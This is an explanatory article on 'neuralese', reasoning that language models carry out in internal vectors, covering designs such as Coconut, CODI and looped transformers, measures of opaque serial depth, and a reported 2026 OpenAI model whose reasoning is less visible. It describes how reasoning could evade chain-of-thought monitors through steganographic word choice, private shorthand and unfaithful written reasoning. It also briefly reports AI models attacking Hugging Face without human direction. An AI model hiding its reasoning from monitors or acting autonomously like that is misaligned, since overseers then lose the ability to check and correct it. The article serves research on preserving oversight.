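# Neuralese: reasoning in a model's internal vectors, and whether it can be translated into human language

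## What is neuralese?

Neuralese is reasoning that an AI model carries out in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and feeds back to itself without first putting it into words. The word dates from 2017, when it referred to messages between small neural networks that cooperated in games. AI safety researchers now use it for reasoning that can happen inside a single language model. It concerns them because today's models work through hard problems largely in writing, which people can read, while vectors must be translated first, and the translation may be wrong.

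### One forward pass

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left when a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break. Software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, a process that Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes for lay readers. At each position in the text, a layer computes something from the running vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the result to the running vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and any vector the model computes along the way an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. A full run through the layers is called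 a forward pass. Each pass yields one token, which is added to the end of the text before the next pass begins.

Suppose the model's first output token is "31". The model presumably computed something like 36 on the way, but 36 never appeared as text. If it existed anywhere, it was as a pattern in the activations. Every language model does this kind of hidden computation all the time, and researchers don't usually call it neuralese.

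The number of layers limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence within one forward pass. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, gives a limit of 470 for Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers and five sequential operations in each. The egg problem needs far fewer steps than that, but a long proof probably needs more.

### The written chain of thought

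A model usually gets past the limit by writing out its intermediate steps. It produces "3 × 12 = 36" token by token, and then "36 − 5 = 31". By the time it reaches the subtraction, 36 is already in the text and enters at the bottom layer like any other token, so the model can use all its layers for the next step. This text, written before the answer, is called the chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem, and credits it with most of the gains in AI reasoning over the previous two years.

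As well as reading the text so far, a later pass can look up activations that the model computed for earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Attention can carry information within a layer or upwards, but not from a late layer down to an early one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) states that only the chain of thought does that in a standard model. Such a model therefore cannot do a sufficiently long sequential computation without putting some of it into text.

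Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people can read that text because of how the model was trained. The model could in principle use "36" to stand for anything, but it learned to produce tokens by imitating human writing. This gives it what they call a natural language prior, meaning that it tends to use words as people do. Later training that rewards correct answers works against this tendency because it only requires the chain of thought to be useful. They judge that this effect has so far been weaker than the prior, but that this could change if developers scale up such training a great deal.

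### Feeding the vectors back

In neuralese, a model reasons without writing out its intermediate steps. In the egg problem, the model would finish the pass that works out 36 and feed the resulting vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025), a research agenda on supervising models through their written reasoning, defines neuralese as feeding activations directly back into earlier layers. Experimental models have done this in two main ways. Meta's Coconut puts a final vector in place of the next token, while looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token.

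Neuralese is attractive because a vector could carry far more information than a token. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the coming years of AI development, estimates the difference. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number in the model's arithmetic. The residual stream holds thousands of such numbers, so a vector could transmit over 1,000 times more. The scenario compares a model that depends on its chain of thought to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to write every thought down and read it again a few minutes later. This is a calculation of capacity, and a model might use only a small part of it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises the possibility that tokens already capture the distinctions between vectors that matter, in which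 case much of what the text leaves out is unnecessary.

A vector that a model feeds back is the same kind of object as the vectors inside one forward pass, but it has a different role. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes this role with two equations. One computation produces a series of vectors from a question Q, E = g(Q). A further computation then uses both the question and the vectors, z = f(Q, E). The vectors in E therefore serve as intermediate results on which later reasoning depends, much as "36" did on the page. If E leaves out the five broken eggs, the later steps can leave them out too. Because f still has access to Q, the output may look plausible anyway, with nothing in the vectors themselves to show that information was lost.

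The other difference is length. Hidden computation within one pass ends at the top layer, whereas a loop can continue. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* reserves "neuralese" for reasoning of arbitrary depth made possible by recurrence, which means feeding vectors back into the model. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds a threshold: a model has left the present paradigm if it can run more than 10,000 heavy sequential operations, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through a format that people can understand. The number is somewhat arbitrary (an earlier version by the researcher Fabien Roger used 100,000), but it reveals a grey area. A model the size of Qwen3-235B that ran all its layers twice would feed vectors back but still perform only about 940 of these operations between one token and the next. The September 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra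 counts as neuralese, which Hashim reports, falls in this grey area. It seems better to treat neuralese as a matter of degree than to look for the point at which it begins.

### Where the word comes from

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) tentatively gave the name "neuralese" to a code that neural networks developed to communicate with each other. The paper was not about language models. In one of its games, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. A neural network controls each car, and the two networks exchange a vector at every step. The networks developed the code themselves during training because it helped them avoid crashes. The vectors might encode each car's exact coordinates at every moment, or only signal when it enters and leaves the intersection, and a person looking at the numbers cannot tell which. The paper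 proposed translating each vector into the phrase that would give a listener the same belief about the world.

Kokotajlo and colleagues applied the word to vectors inside a model. In their scenario, a fictional company makes a breakthrough in March 2027 that they call "neuralese recurrence and memory". The model passes its residual stream back to its early layers and keeps long-term memories as bundles of vectors, some of which many copies of the model share. Kokotajlo's group chose the name because such vectors, unlike English words, would probably be hard for people to interpret.

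Most technical writing since then has followed them, though there has been some confusion. Biswas describes safety researchers misunderstanding one another because some took "neuralese" to mean indefinitely long chains of recurrent activations, and others an alien language written in tokens. The taxonomy quoted above was an attempt to settle on the first meaning.

The press uses the word more loosely. A safety report that Microsoft published in December 2026, as paraphrased in *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), uses it for any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) described it in Axios as a language in which AI agents talk to each other, and noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had not specified which agents do this or how widely.

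Some experimental agents exchange vectors, which revives the 2017 sense of "neuralese" with larger models. MBZUAI's *Mind meld* describes a method for agents to share latent thoughts instead of sentences, on the grounds that language is "sequential, ambiguous, and imprecise". Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents using text, and generated 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer tokens.

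The two senses of neuralese are similar for the purpose of supervision. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) proposes measuring how long a computation can run without passing through text. By that measure, a group of agents that pass vectors to one another counts as one long unread chain, as does a single model looping on its own output. Agents that write to one another in ordinary text don't lengthen the chain, however many there are.

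### What neuralese is not

Microsoft's definition would also cover several ways that *text* can fail its reader. Schulz rightly separates these from neuralese because they need different remedies.

Text can drift into private shorthand. A model solving the egg problem might start writing "bx3·12 brk5 → 31", and after more training something harder to read. Schulz calls this linguistic drift, and reports that evaluators of OpenAI's o3 model found it using unusual terms in non-standard ways, to the point that it had a distinct dialect. Baronchelli recalls a case from 2017, when two negotiating bots at Facebook learned from each other and began to diverge from human language, until the researchers held one of them fixed. Drift can also be hard to notice, because ordinary English words can take on local meanings. In Baronchelli's own experiments, groups of ten agents had to label six objects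 with no distinguishing features, and some called them "red" and "green". Late in a follow-up run, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for agents from different groups. Someone trying to decipher these words at least has discrete symbols to work with, and can track when each one occurs.

Messages can also be hidden in text that reads normally, which is called steganography. Schulz gives the example of a model choosing between synonyms. It might end the egg problem with "left" or "remaining", and the choice could pass one bit to a later step or to another model that knows the code. He also lists alien reasoning, which uses familiar words for concepts that belong to no human field. Reading it is like reading a proof in very abstract mathematics without the training. The same difficulty could arise with vectors.

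A chain of thought can also misreport the computation. Suppose the model found "31" in a leaked answer key and wrote out the multiplication and subtraction afterwards. The text would be legible and the arithmetic correct, but it would be a false account of how the model got its answer. Drawing on work by Emmons and colleagues, Schulz separates cases where the model needs the chain of thought to reach its result from cases where it does not and may be rationalising. Models of 2025 reported their steps faithfully when they needed the chain of thought, but not reliably when they did not. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that activations often carry a decisive part of the computation before the text reveals it, including signs of whether a future answer will be correct. All of this happens in ordinary models, which feed back only tokens. A translation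 of neuralese is also text, so it could misreport the computation in the same way.

### Two questions

Researchers can test a model's internal vectors for a chosen property or convert them back into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes both approaches for models that reason in vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the vectors that Coconut feeds back should count as unreadable, and assume so only for their calculation.

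Checking a translation of neuralese is harder than producing one. Andreas and colleagues remarked that neuralese has no bilingual speakers and no parallel texts to learn it from. Suppose a translator looks at a vector from the egg problem and reports that the model has stored the number 36 and will subtract 5 next. The translator could have guessed this from the question alone. Even if 36 can be recovered from the vector, the model's next step might not use it, and the report would then be wrong about what the model computed. Researchers therefore need to find out both what people can read from the vectors that a model feeds back to itself and how to tell whether the reading is right.

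## How does a model reason in vectors instead of words?

The information available to a translator depends on how a model produces its vectors and where it sends them. Coconut and looped transformers differ in both respects, and several designs from 2026 feed a vector back into the model alongside an ordinary word. These designs leave from about two to a thousand times as much reasoning unread as an ordinary model does.

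### Coconut

Most work on continuous thoughts starts from a design that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built at Meta and named Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model turns h, the vector at the end of a forward pass (its last hidden state), into a token, and then looks up the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token at the bottom layer. Coconut skips both steps and passes h straight to the bottom layer as the next input. If the question consists of tokens x₁ to xᵢ, the last of them a marker that switches the model into latent mode, the inputs up to a later position t are

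[e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁]

where e(x) is the embedding of token x. Each h takes a full forward pass to compute and then serves as the input to the next pass. Another marker ends latent mode, after which the model writes text as usual. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that chose when to stop, found that a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, and used the fixed number.

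A pretrained model cannot do this straight away, because its bottom layer has only ever received word embeddings. The training therefore starts from written solutions and removes them step by step from the front. For the egg problem, the model would first learn to write "3 × 12 = 36", "36 − 5 = 31" and the answer. In the next stage two vectors take the place of the multiplication, and the model still has to write the subtraction. Then four vectors replace both steps and only the answer remains. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the training loss at stage k as

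Lₖ = E[−log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | hₖ, x)]

where x is the question, s₁ to s_M are the written steps, and hₖ is the latent state that replaces the first k of them. The loss covers only the text that remains. Nothing rewards the vectors for containing "36", or for resembling the sentence they replaced, provided they help the model write what follows. Hao and colleagues point this out themselves, and see in it a chance for the model to learn better representations of a reasoning step than human language offers. For a translator it means that the deleted sentence is a poor answer key, since the vector may have taken over its job without keeping its content.

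They tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GSM8k consists of school word problems like the one about eggs. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented creatures. The model has to find a chain of rules leading from one name to another, and ProsQA has more dead ends. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
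| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's vectors, without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On arithmetic, Coconut scored almost nine points below written reasoning, though it needed only about 8 tokens, compared with 25 for the written solutions. On ProsQA it scored almost twenty points higher. The row for pause tokens makes it doubtful that the vectors produced that lead. A pause token is a fixed placeholder that gives the model another position to compute at, without returning any result to the bottom layer. With the same staged training, pause tokens did practically as well as vectors on both logic puzzles. Feeding the vectors back made a clear difference only on arithmetic, where the gap was ten points.

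### CODI

In staged training, if the model learns a vector badly at one stage, or forgets it later, the error carries over into every stage after that. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid this by using a single stage, in which one network learns two tasks side by side. As a teacher, it reads the question and learns to write out the solution. As a student, it reads the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. A small extra network adjusts each vector before it goes back into the main network.

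The link between the two tasks is a single token. Both runs reach the words "The answer is:", and at the colon the training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's, at every layer. The matching loss is the average absolute difference:

L_match = (1/N) Σₗ |h_teacher,ₗ − h_student,ₗ|

for a model with N layers. This term changes only the student's side, and the full loss is a weighted sum of it and the ordinary losses for the teacher's text and the student's answer. The colon is a good place to match because the teacher has by then attended to every written step, so its activations there reflect what the reasoning contributed. One precaution turned out to matter a great deal. Shen and colleagues cut the last step from the written solutions, which in the egg problem would be "36 − 5 = 31", because otherwise the teacher could simply copy 31 from the page, and its activations would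 then have little reasoning in them to pass on. Leaving the last step in lowered accuracy from 43.7 to 31.7 per cent.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7 per cent on GSM8k, compared with 44.1 for written reasoning. The gap was wider with Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times larger, where CODI scored 55.6 and written reasoning 61.6. Without the matching term, which supervises one position after the reasoning ends, the GPT-2 score dropped to 24.5, so most of the benefit comes from that term. The six vectors have no target of their own, so the model can compute them in any way that leads to the right result at that position.

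CODI also helps to explain Coconut's success on logic puzzles. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained both designs on GPT-2 under the same conditions. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 98.0 per cent and the version with pause tokens scored 95.4. CODI, which feeds vectors back but lacks Coconut's staged training, scored 80.0, about the same as written reasoning at 79.0. On arithmetic, CODI scored 41.8, almost the same as written reasoning at 41.9, while Coconut scored 35.7 and pause tokens 26.4. The staged training therefore seems to account for most of the gain on the puzzles. The case for reasoning in vectors has to rest on arithmetic, where vectors have at best equalled text.

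### Looped transformers

A looped transformer keeps writing tokens but does more work before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the best-known example, called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and about 800 billion tokens of text. It has a prelude of two layers that reads the input, a core of four layers that repeats, and a coda of two layers that turns the result into word probabilities. With r loops, the computation is

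e = P(x), s₀ = random noise, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, p = C(s_r)

where P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda. Only eight layers exist, but at 32 loops the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 in sequence.

The core receives both the input e and its own previous state on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small repeated steps and needs the data at each step. If the core received e only at the start, the loop would be unstable. The loop starts from noise for a related reason, which is to encourage the model to settle on the same final state wherever it began.

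During training, the software draws a random number of loops for each batch of text so that the model learns to give a usable answer whenever the loop stops. The average is about 32, but most draws are somewhat lower and a few are far higher. After training, the user can choose the number of loops. On the harder set of ARC, a school science test, accuracy rose from 23 per cent with 4 loops to 38 per cent with 32. On GSM8k, with worked examples in the prompt, the model solved no problems with one loop and 35 to 42 per cent with 32, depending on how strictly the test matched answers. Accuracy levelled off sooner on easier tasks, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage and needed about eight loops.

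Huginn can also stop looping automatically once another loop barely changes its word probabilities (a divergence below 0.0005 from the previous loop). It wasn't trained to do this, but the rule lowered its score on a conversation test only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions on moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more loops than questions on high-school mathematics. It is hard to say what the extra loops do, and it would be rash to interpret them as deliberation.

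Later work has kept the basic idea. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) lists the looped language models of Zhu and colleagues (2025) and the variable-depth LoopFormer (2026) among its predecessors. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes another model with a repeated core, which receives feedback only on its final output. The paper notes that extra loops do not lengthen the input or output, whereas each continuous thought in Coconut takes up a position in the context.

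### Soft tokens and vectors beside words

Soft tokens are roughly midway between words and unrestricted vectors. Suppose that after "36 − 5 =" a model gives "31" a probability of 80 per cent, "30" 15 per cent and "41" 5 per cent. An ordinary model samples one of these tokens and uses it as the next input. A model using soft tokens instead uses the weighted mixture 0.80 e(31) + 0.15 e(30) + 0.05 e(41), where e is a token's embedding, so the next input still includes the less likely candidates. A person can still list the tokens in the mixture and their weights, which is impossible for an arbitrary hidden state.

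A design from Microsoft and two universities keeps the sampled word and adds the hidden state to it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed back

W_H hₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

where eₜ is the embedding of the token just written, hₜ₋₁ is the top-layer vector that produced it, and W_H and W_G are matrices that the model learns. The function σ turns the token's part into numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state thus carries the content and the token acts as a set of dimmer switches on it. Someone watching the model would see an ordinary chain of thought, while a vector with far more capacity travelled next to it. Wang and colleagues mention three other designs from 2026 that do something similar but return a vector from the middle layers.

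### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth can be used to compare how much unread reasoning these designs allow. It is based on a limit of ordinary transformers, in which a later layer's result can reach earlier layers only through the emitted token. For example, if a model works out 36 at layer 40, layer 10 cannot use it until "36" appears in the text.

If each layer counts as one step, a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning performs 60,000 steps in sequence, but it writes a token after every 60. If it runs all its layers twice for each token, it performs 120 steps between tokens. If it produces 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row, it performs 60,000 steps without writing a token, plus a last pass that processes the final vector and begins the answer. The total amount of sequential computation is about the same as with 1,000 written tokens, but a person can no longer read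 the reasoning between the first step and the answer.

Counting layers is only a shorthand, since designs differ in what they call a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit theory to define opaque serial depth formally. They treat the computation as a network of simple gates, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points that people can read, such as tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size because a gigantic lookup table could reproduce any model in very few steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, they calculated an upper bound of 11,662.

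Redwood Research allows more powerful gates and offers an approximate formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens. The logarithms appear because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, all pairs at once, so that a sum of 8,192 numbers takes only 13 rounds. For the 60-layer model, assuming vectors of that length and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 and the whole model 5,160. Two loops double this, and 1,000 continuous thoughts bring it to about 5.2 million. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000. The same formula gives only about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, less than half the figure from Google DeepMind, so multiples are more trustworthy than absolute numbers.

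The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable, and the two groups disagree about soft tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as readable because the mixtures consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed. They concede that a mixture can in principle hold vastly more possibilities than a word, but cite a 2025 finding by Wu and colleagues that only a few of these matter in practice. Redwood Research rejects soft tokens because the human text the model learned from contained no such mixtures, and a sum of several embeddings has no clear counterpart in language. For 1,000 soft tokens in the 60-layer model, the measure is therefore 60 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard and 60,000 by Redwood's. Redwood's position looks safer as a rule to apply before training because it doesn't rely on how a particular model behaves, but it gives little indication of whether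 people could read a given mixture.

The same uncertainty applies to DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind has released. The model drafts many tokens together and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read what passes between rounds, and at roughly 48 times if they cannot. The model normally stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces the larger figure to about a third.

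Full-bandwidth transformers show why readable text doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Wang and colleagues correctly say that their design adds no serial depth in the asymptotic sense, because an ordinary model that writes T tokens also runs its layers T times in sequence. But in an ordinary model, each pass goes through a word. Their design adds a second path alongside the words, and Redwood Research counts the full length of that path as opaque depth. A 60-layer model of this kind that wrote 1,000 legible tokens would have an opaque depth of 60,000.

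Depth also sets only an upper limit on the reasoning a model could do without anyone reading it, and a model might use most of a long chain of vectors to do very little.

### What developers gain

Speed is the easiest gain to demonstrate. On an Nvidia A100 chip, GPT-2 took 0.17 seconds to solve a GSM8k problem with terse written equations and 0.062 seconds with CODI's six vectors, according to Shen and colleagues. With written solutions in full sentences, it took 0.36 seconds, almost six times as long as with CODI. Full-bandwidth models reuse a vector they have already computed, so the feedback adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, an early version also tended to reach its answers in fewer words. That reduction shrank after the model trained on written solutions by ordinary models, which presumably taught it to write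 out every step again.

Developers also hope to use computation where it is needed. Hao and colleagues observe that many words in a written solution are there for grammar. An ordinary model still uses about as much computation on each of these words as on the one that determines the answer. A looped model can run longer at the difficult points.

Another attraction of reasoning in vectors is that the model doesn't have to commit to one next step. A model that writes its reasoning does, and may not recover if it picks badly. In a ProsQA example from Hao and colleagues, the model with written reasoning reached a dead end and then invented a rule to get out of it. A vector could keep several options open until more of the puzzle is clear, though whether Coconut's vectors do so is disputed. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* points out that commitment also makes precise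 computation possible. Once a model has written "36", its next pass starts from exactly 36, whereas a vector may represent a mix of neighbouring values. This could be one reason continuous thoughts have done comparatively poorly at arithmetic.

### What has held the designs back

Ordinary transformers train efficiently because every token in the training text is known in advance, so they can process all positions at once. The model can't do this with continuous thoughts, because it has to compute each one before it can start on the next. With n continuous thoughts, Coconut needs n + 1 passes in sequence for each training example, which Hao and colleagues describe as an obstacle to efficient training.

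By 2026 this had been partly solved for designs that keep their tokens. Wang and colleagues first run an ordinary pass over the whole text, then shift the resulting vectors one position to the right, combine them with the known tokens and run the model again on all positions at once. They do this only towards the end of training. Three quarters of their batches use one pass, 22 per cent two and 3 per cent three, which comes to 1.28 times the usual computation. The method can't be applied directly to Coconut, because its vector positions contain no tokens.

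Unstable training is a related problem. The training signal reaches CODI's first vector only from the answer, six or more steps away, and Shen and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with longer chains. Geiping and colleagues send the signal back through only the last eight loops, mainly to save memory. Two of their large training runs failed before the third succeeded. In one, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model predicted the same thing everywhere. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one. Rearranging the normalisation steps and greatly lowering the learning rate solved both problems.

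The full-bandwidth design had a similar problem. Models trained on one and two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer, but a small share of three-pass batches kept them stable, even over 1,000 passes. Wang and colleagues say they do not know why three passes suffice, and that training schedules that used less compute sometimes failed.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that extra loops also increase delay and memory use, because each one adds another full pass through the repeated layers and normally stores its own set of attention data. Geiping and colleagues found that loops could share this storage without a loss on their conversation test. Redwood Research warns that when late loops overwrite the data of early ones, the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop computed at the previous token. Results can then pass from the last loop back to the first without going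 through a word, so opaque depth grows with the length of the text instead of being limited by the number of loops. A developer might introduce this path just to save memory.

Another open problem is how to train these models with reinforcement learning, the method that produced the strongest written reasoning. It typically has a model attempt a task many times, then adjusts the model according to how probable each attempt was and how well it turned out. CODI computes its vectors without randomness, so it reasons the same way each time it attempts a question, which leaves little to compare. Full-bandwidth models still sample words, so their attempts can vary. But after each update, calculating an old attempt's probability requires recomputing its vectors in order, because each depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues suggested reusing the stored vectors or approximating them in a few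 parallel passes, but had not tried either in reinforcement learning.

Published results also come mostly from small models. Coconut was first built on GPT-2, and *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) still used Coconut's 124-million-parameter version, in a study that took about eight hours on one chip. Shen and colleagues report that Coconut had failed to work on larger models, and their own method, CODI, compared less well with written reasoning when they used a model with a billion parameters. Huginn is larger, but its abilities were roughly those of open models from early 2024 and earlier.

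The best recent evidence that feedback can help with general abilities comes from the full-bandwidth models, which have a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction training, the version that used 1.28 times the usual computation solved 71.0 per cent of GSM8k problems with feedback on and 67.9 per cent with it off. An ordinary model scored 68.4 per cent after the same number of tokens and 70.1 per cent after 1 trillion. On MATH-500, feedback made the model slightly worse unless it also read the question twice.

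## How much do today's leading models reason without words?

In late 2026, leading models still write out their reasoning on hard problems, and there is no public evidence that any of them reasons at length in vectors alone. But they can now solve much harder problems without writing anything down first, and OpenAI has reportedly begun to loop some of the layers in its best model.

### The position in mid-2025

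In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that AI systems that think in human language give developers a rare opportunity to check the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accepted that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and warned that it might not last, so they asked developers to consider how development decisions would affect it. They were confident in monitoring partly because the serial limit of ordinary transformers meant that a model had to think out loud to do hard tasks.

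OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) was still encouraging. It found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, and that models were easier to monitor when they wrote more.

The argument from the serial limit allows written reasoning to become shorter in two ways. A developer can raise the limit by building a deeper model, or a model can learn to do more within the same limit, so that fewer tasks require written reasoning. Both may have happened since.

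### The report on Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. Hashim explains that looping lets a company get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026) wrote in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had used the technique in part of Astra's architecture.

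The news alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on opaque serial depth at Redwood Research, wrote that if true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face in July without human direction, and that their chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened.

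Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

### What a factor of two allows

On a problem that takes a fixed number of sequential steps, a model with twice the depth has to write about half as many tokens before answering. A model that feeds back continuous thoughts could solve it without writing any of these intermediate tokens. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to GPT-4 than to such a model, and its reasoning is hard to call neuralese in the full sense.

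Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the remaining limit on depth to make it hard for a model to do much planning in one forward pass. They cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems that a longer serial computation can solve efficiently. The result is about how problems scale, so we can't use it to work out exactly how long a plan Astra could form without writing.

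Doubling the depth is still a big step by recent standards. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models had grown so slowly that a doubling would equal years of ordinary scaling, though the Chinese model Kimi K3 is a recent exception. The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate the increase, since OpenAI's best models just before Astra could have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If Astra's predecessor had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. Redwood Research considers an increase of two or three times possible. It recommends that developers with secret designs state their models' depth as a multiple of a publicly documented model's depth. GPT-4's depth is not publicly documented.

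Looping by itself does not make a model harder to read. A model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as one with 120 separate layers, and nobody would say the second one reasons in neuralese. But looping makes it easier for the developer to add depth, because it reuses existing layers instead of adding new ones that make the model larger.

This is why critics still object to the direction. Several of the experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expected other companies to adopt looping and extend it until models reasoned in ways that people could not follow at all. In his reply to Pachocki, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also considered what might follow Astra even if OpenAI went no further. Some researchers want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance, and Hashim reports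 that they saw any step in that direction as "crossing the Rubicon". This objection depends on a forecast of what competitors will do, so it could still stand even if Pachocki is entirely right about Astra's depth. He seems to share some of the worry. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that he has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

### Tests without written working

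Depth only sets an upper limit, so researchers also test what models can do when they have to answer immediately. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 43 such benchmarks with over 30,000 questions. It compares a model's success with the time t that a person would need for each task, and fits a curve that can be written as

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time after correcting for guessing. The exponent s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon had been doubling about once a year and had reached about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model older than Astra.

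The suite was too easy to measure Astra properly. Researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks, and it scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had done so on four. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the slope s is only 0.28. The curve is so flat that making a task ten times as long as the horizon would lower success only from 50 to 35 per cent. A small change in the data can therefore move the horizon a long way, and its 95 per cent confidence interval starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

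To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the horizon down to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave 9 minutes, but this also removed its best results. Overall, they guessed 15 to 40 minutes.

That guess is very rough. Astra might solve some two-hour tasks, so assuming it solves none may be too pessimistic. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate rises to 43 minutes. The estimate could also be too high, because Astra may have been trained on some of the public questions and memorized the answers. The interval for GPT-5.5 is also wide, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Taken at face value, the rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would have taken two to four years at the earlier pace.

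The estimate is more stable under a stricter standard, an 80 per cent success rate. Astra meets that standard on tasks that take a person about 1 minute, or 1.5 minutes if the fit includes the imaginary benchmarks. It therefore seems to reason reliably without words only on tasks much shorter than the headline estimate suggests.

The individual scores are probably the best evidence of a change, because both models answered the same kinds of question. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right when it answered without written reasoning.

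| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
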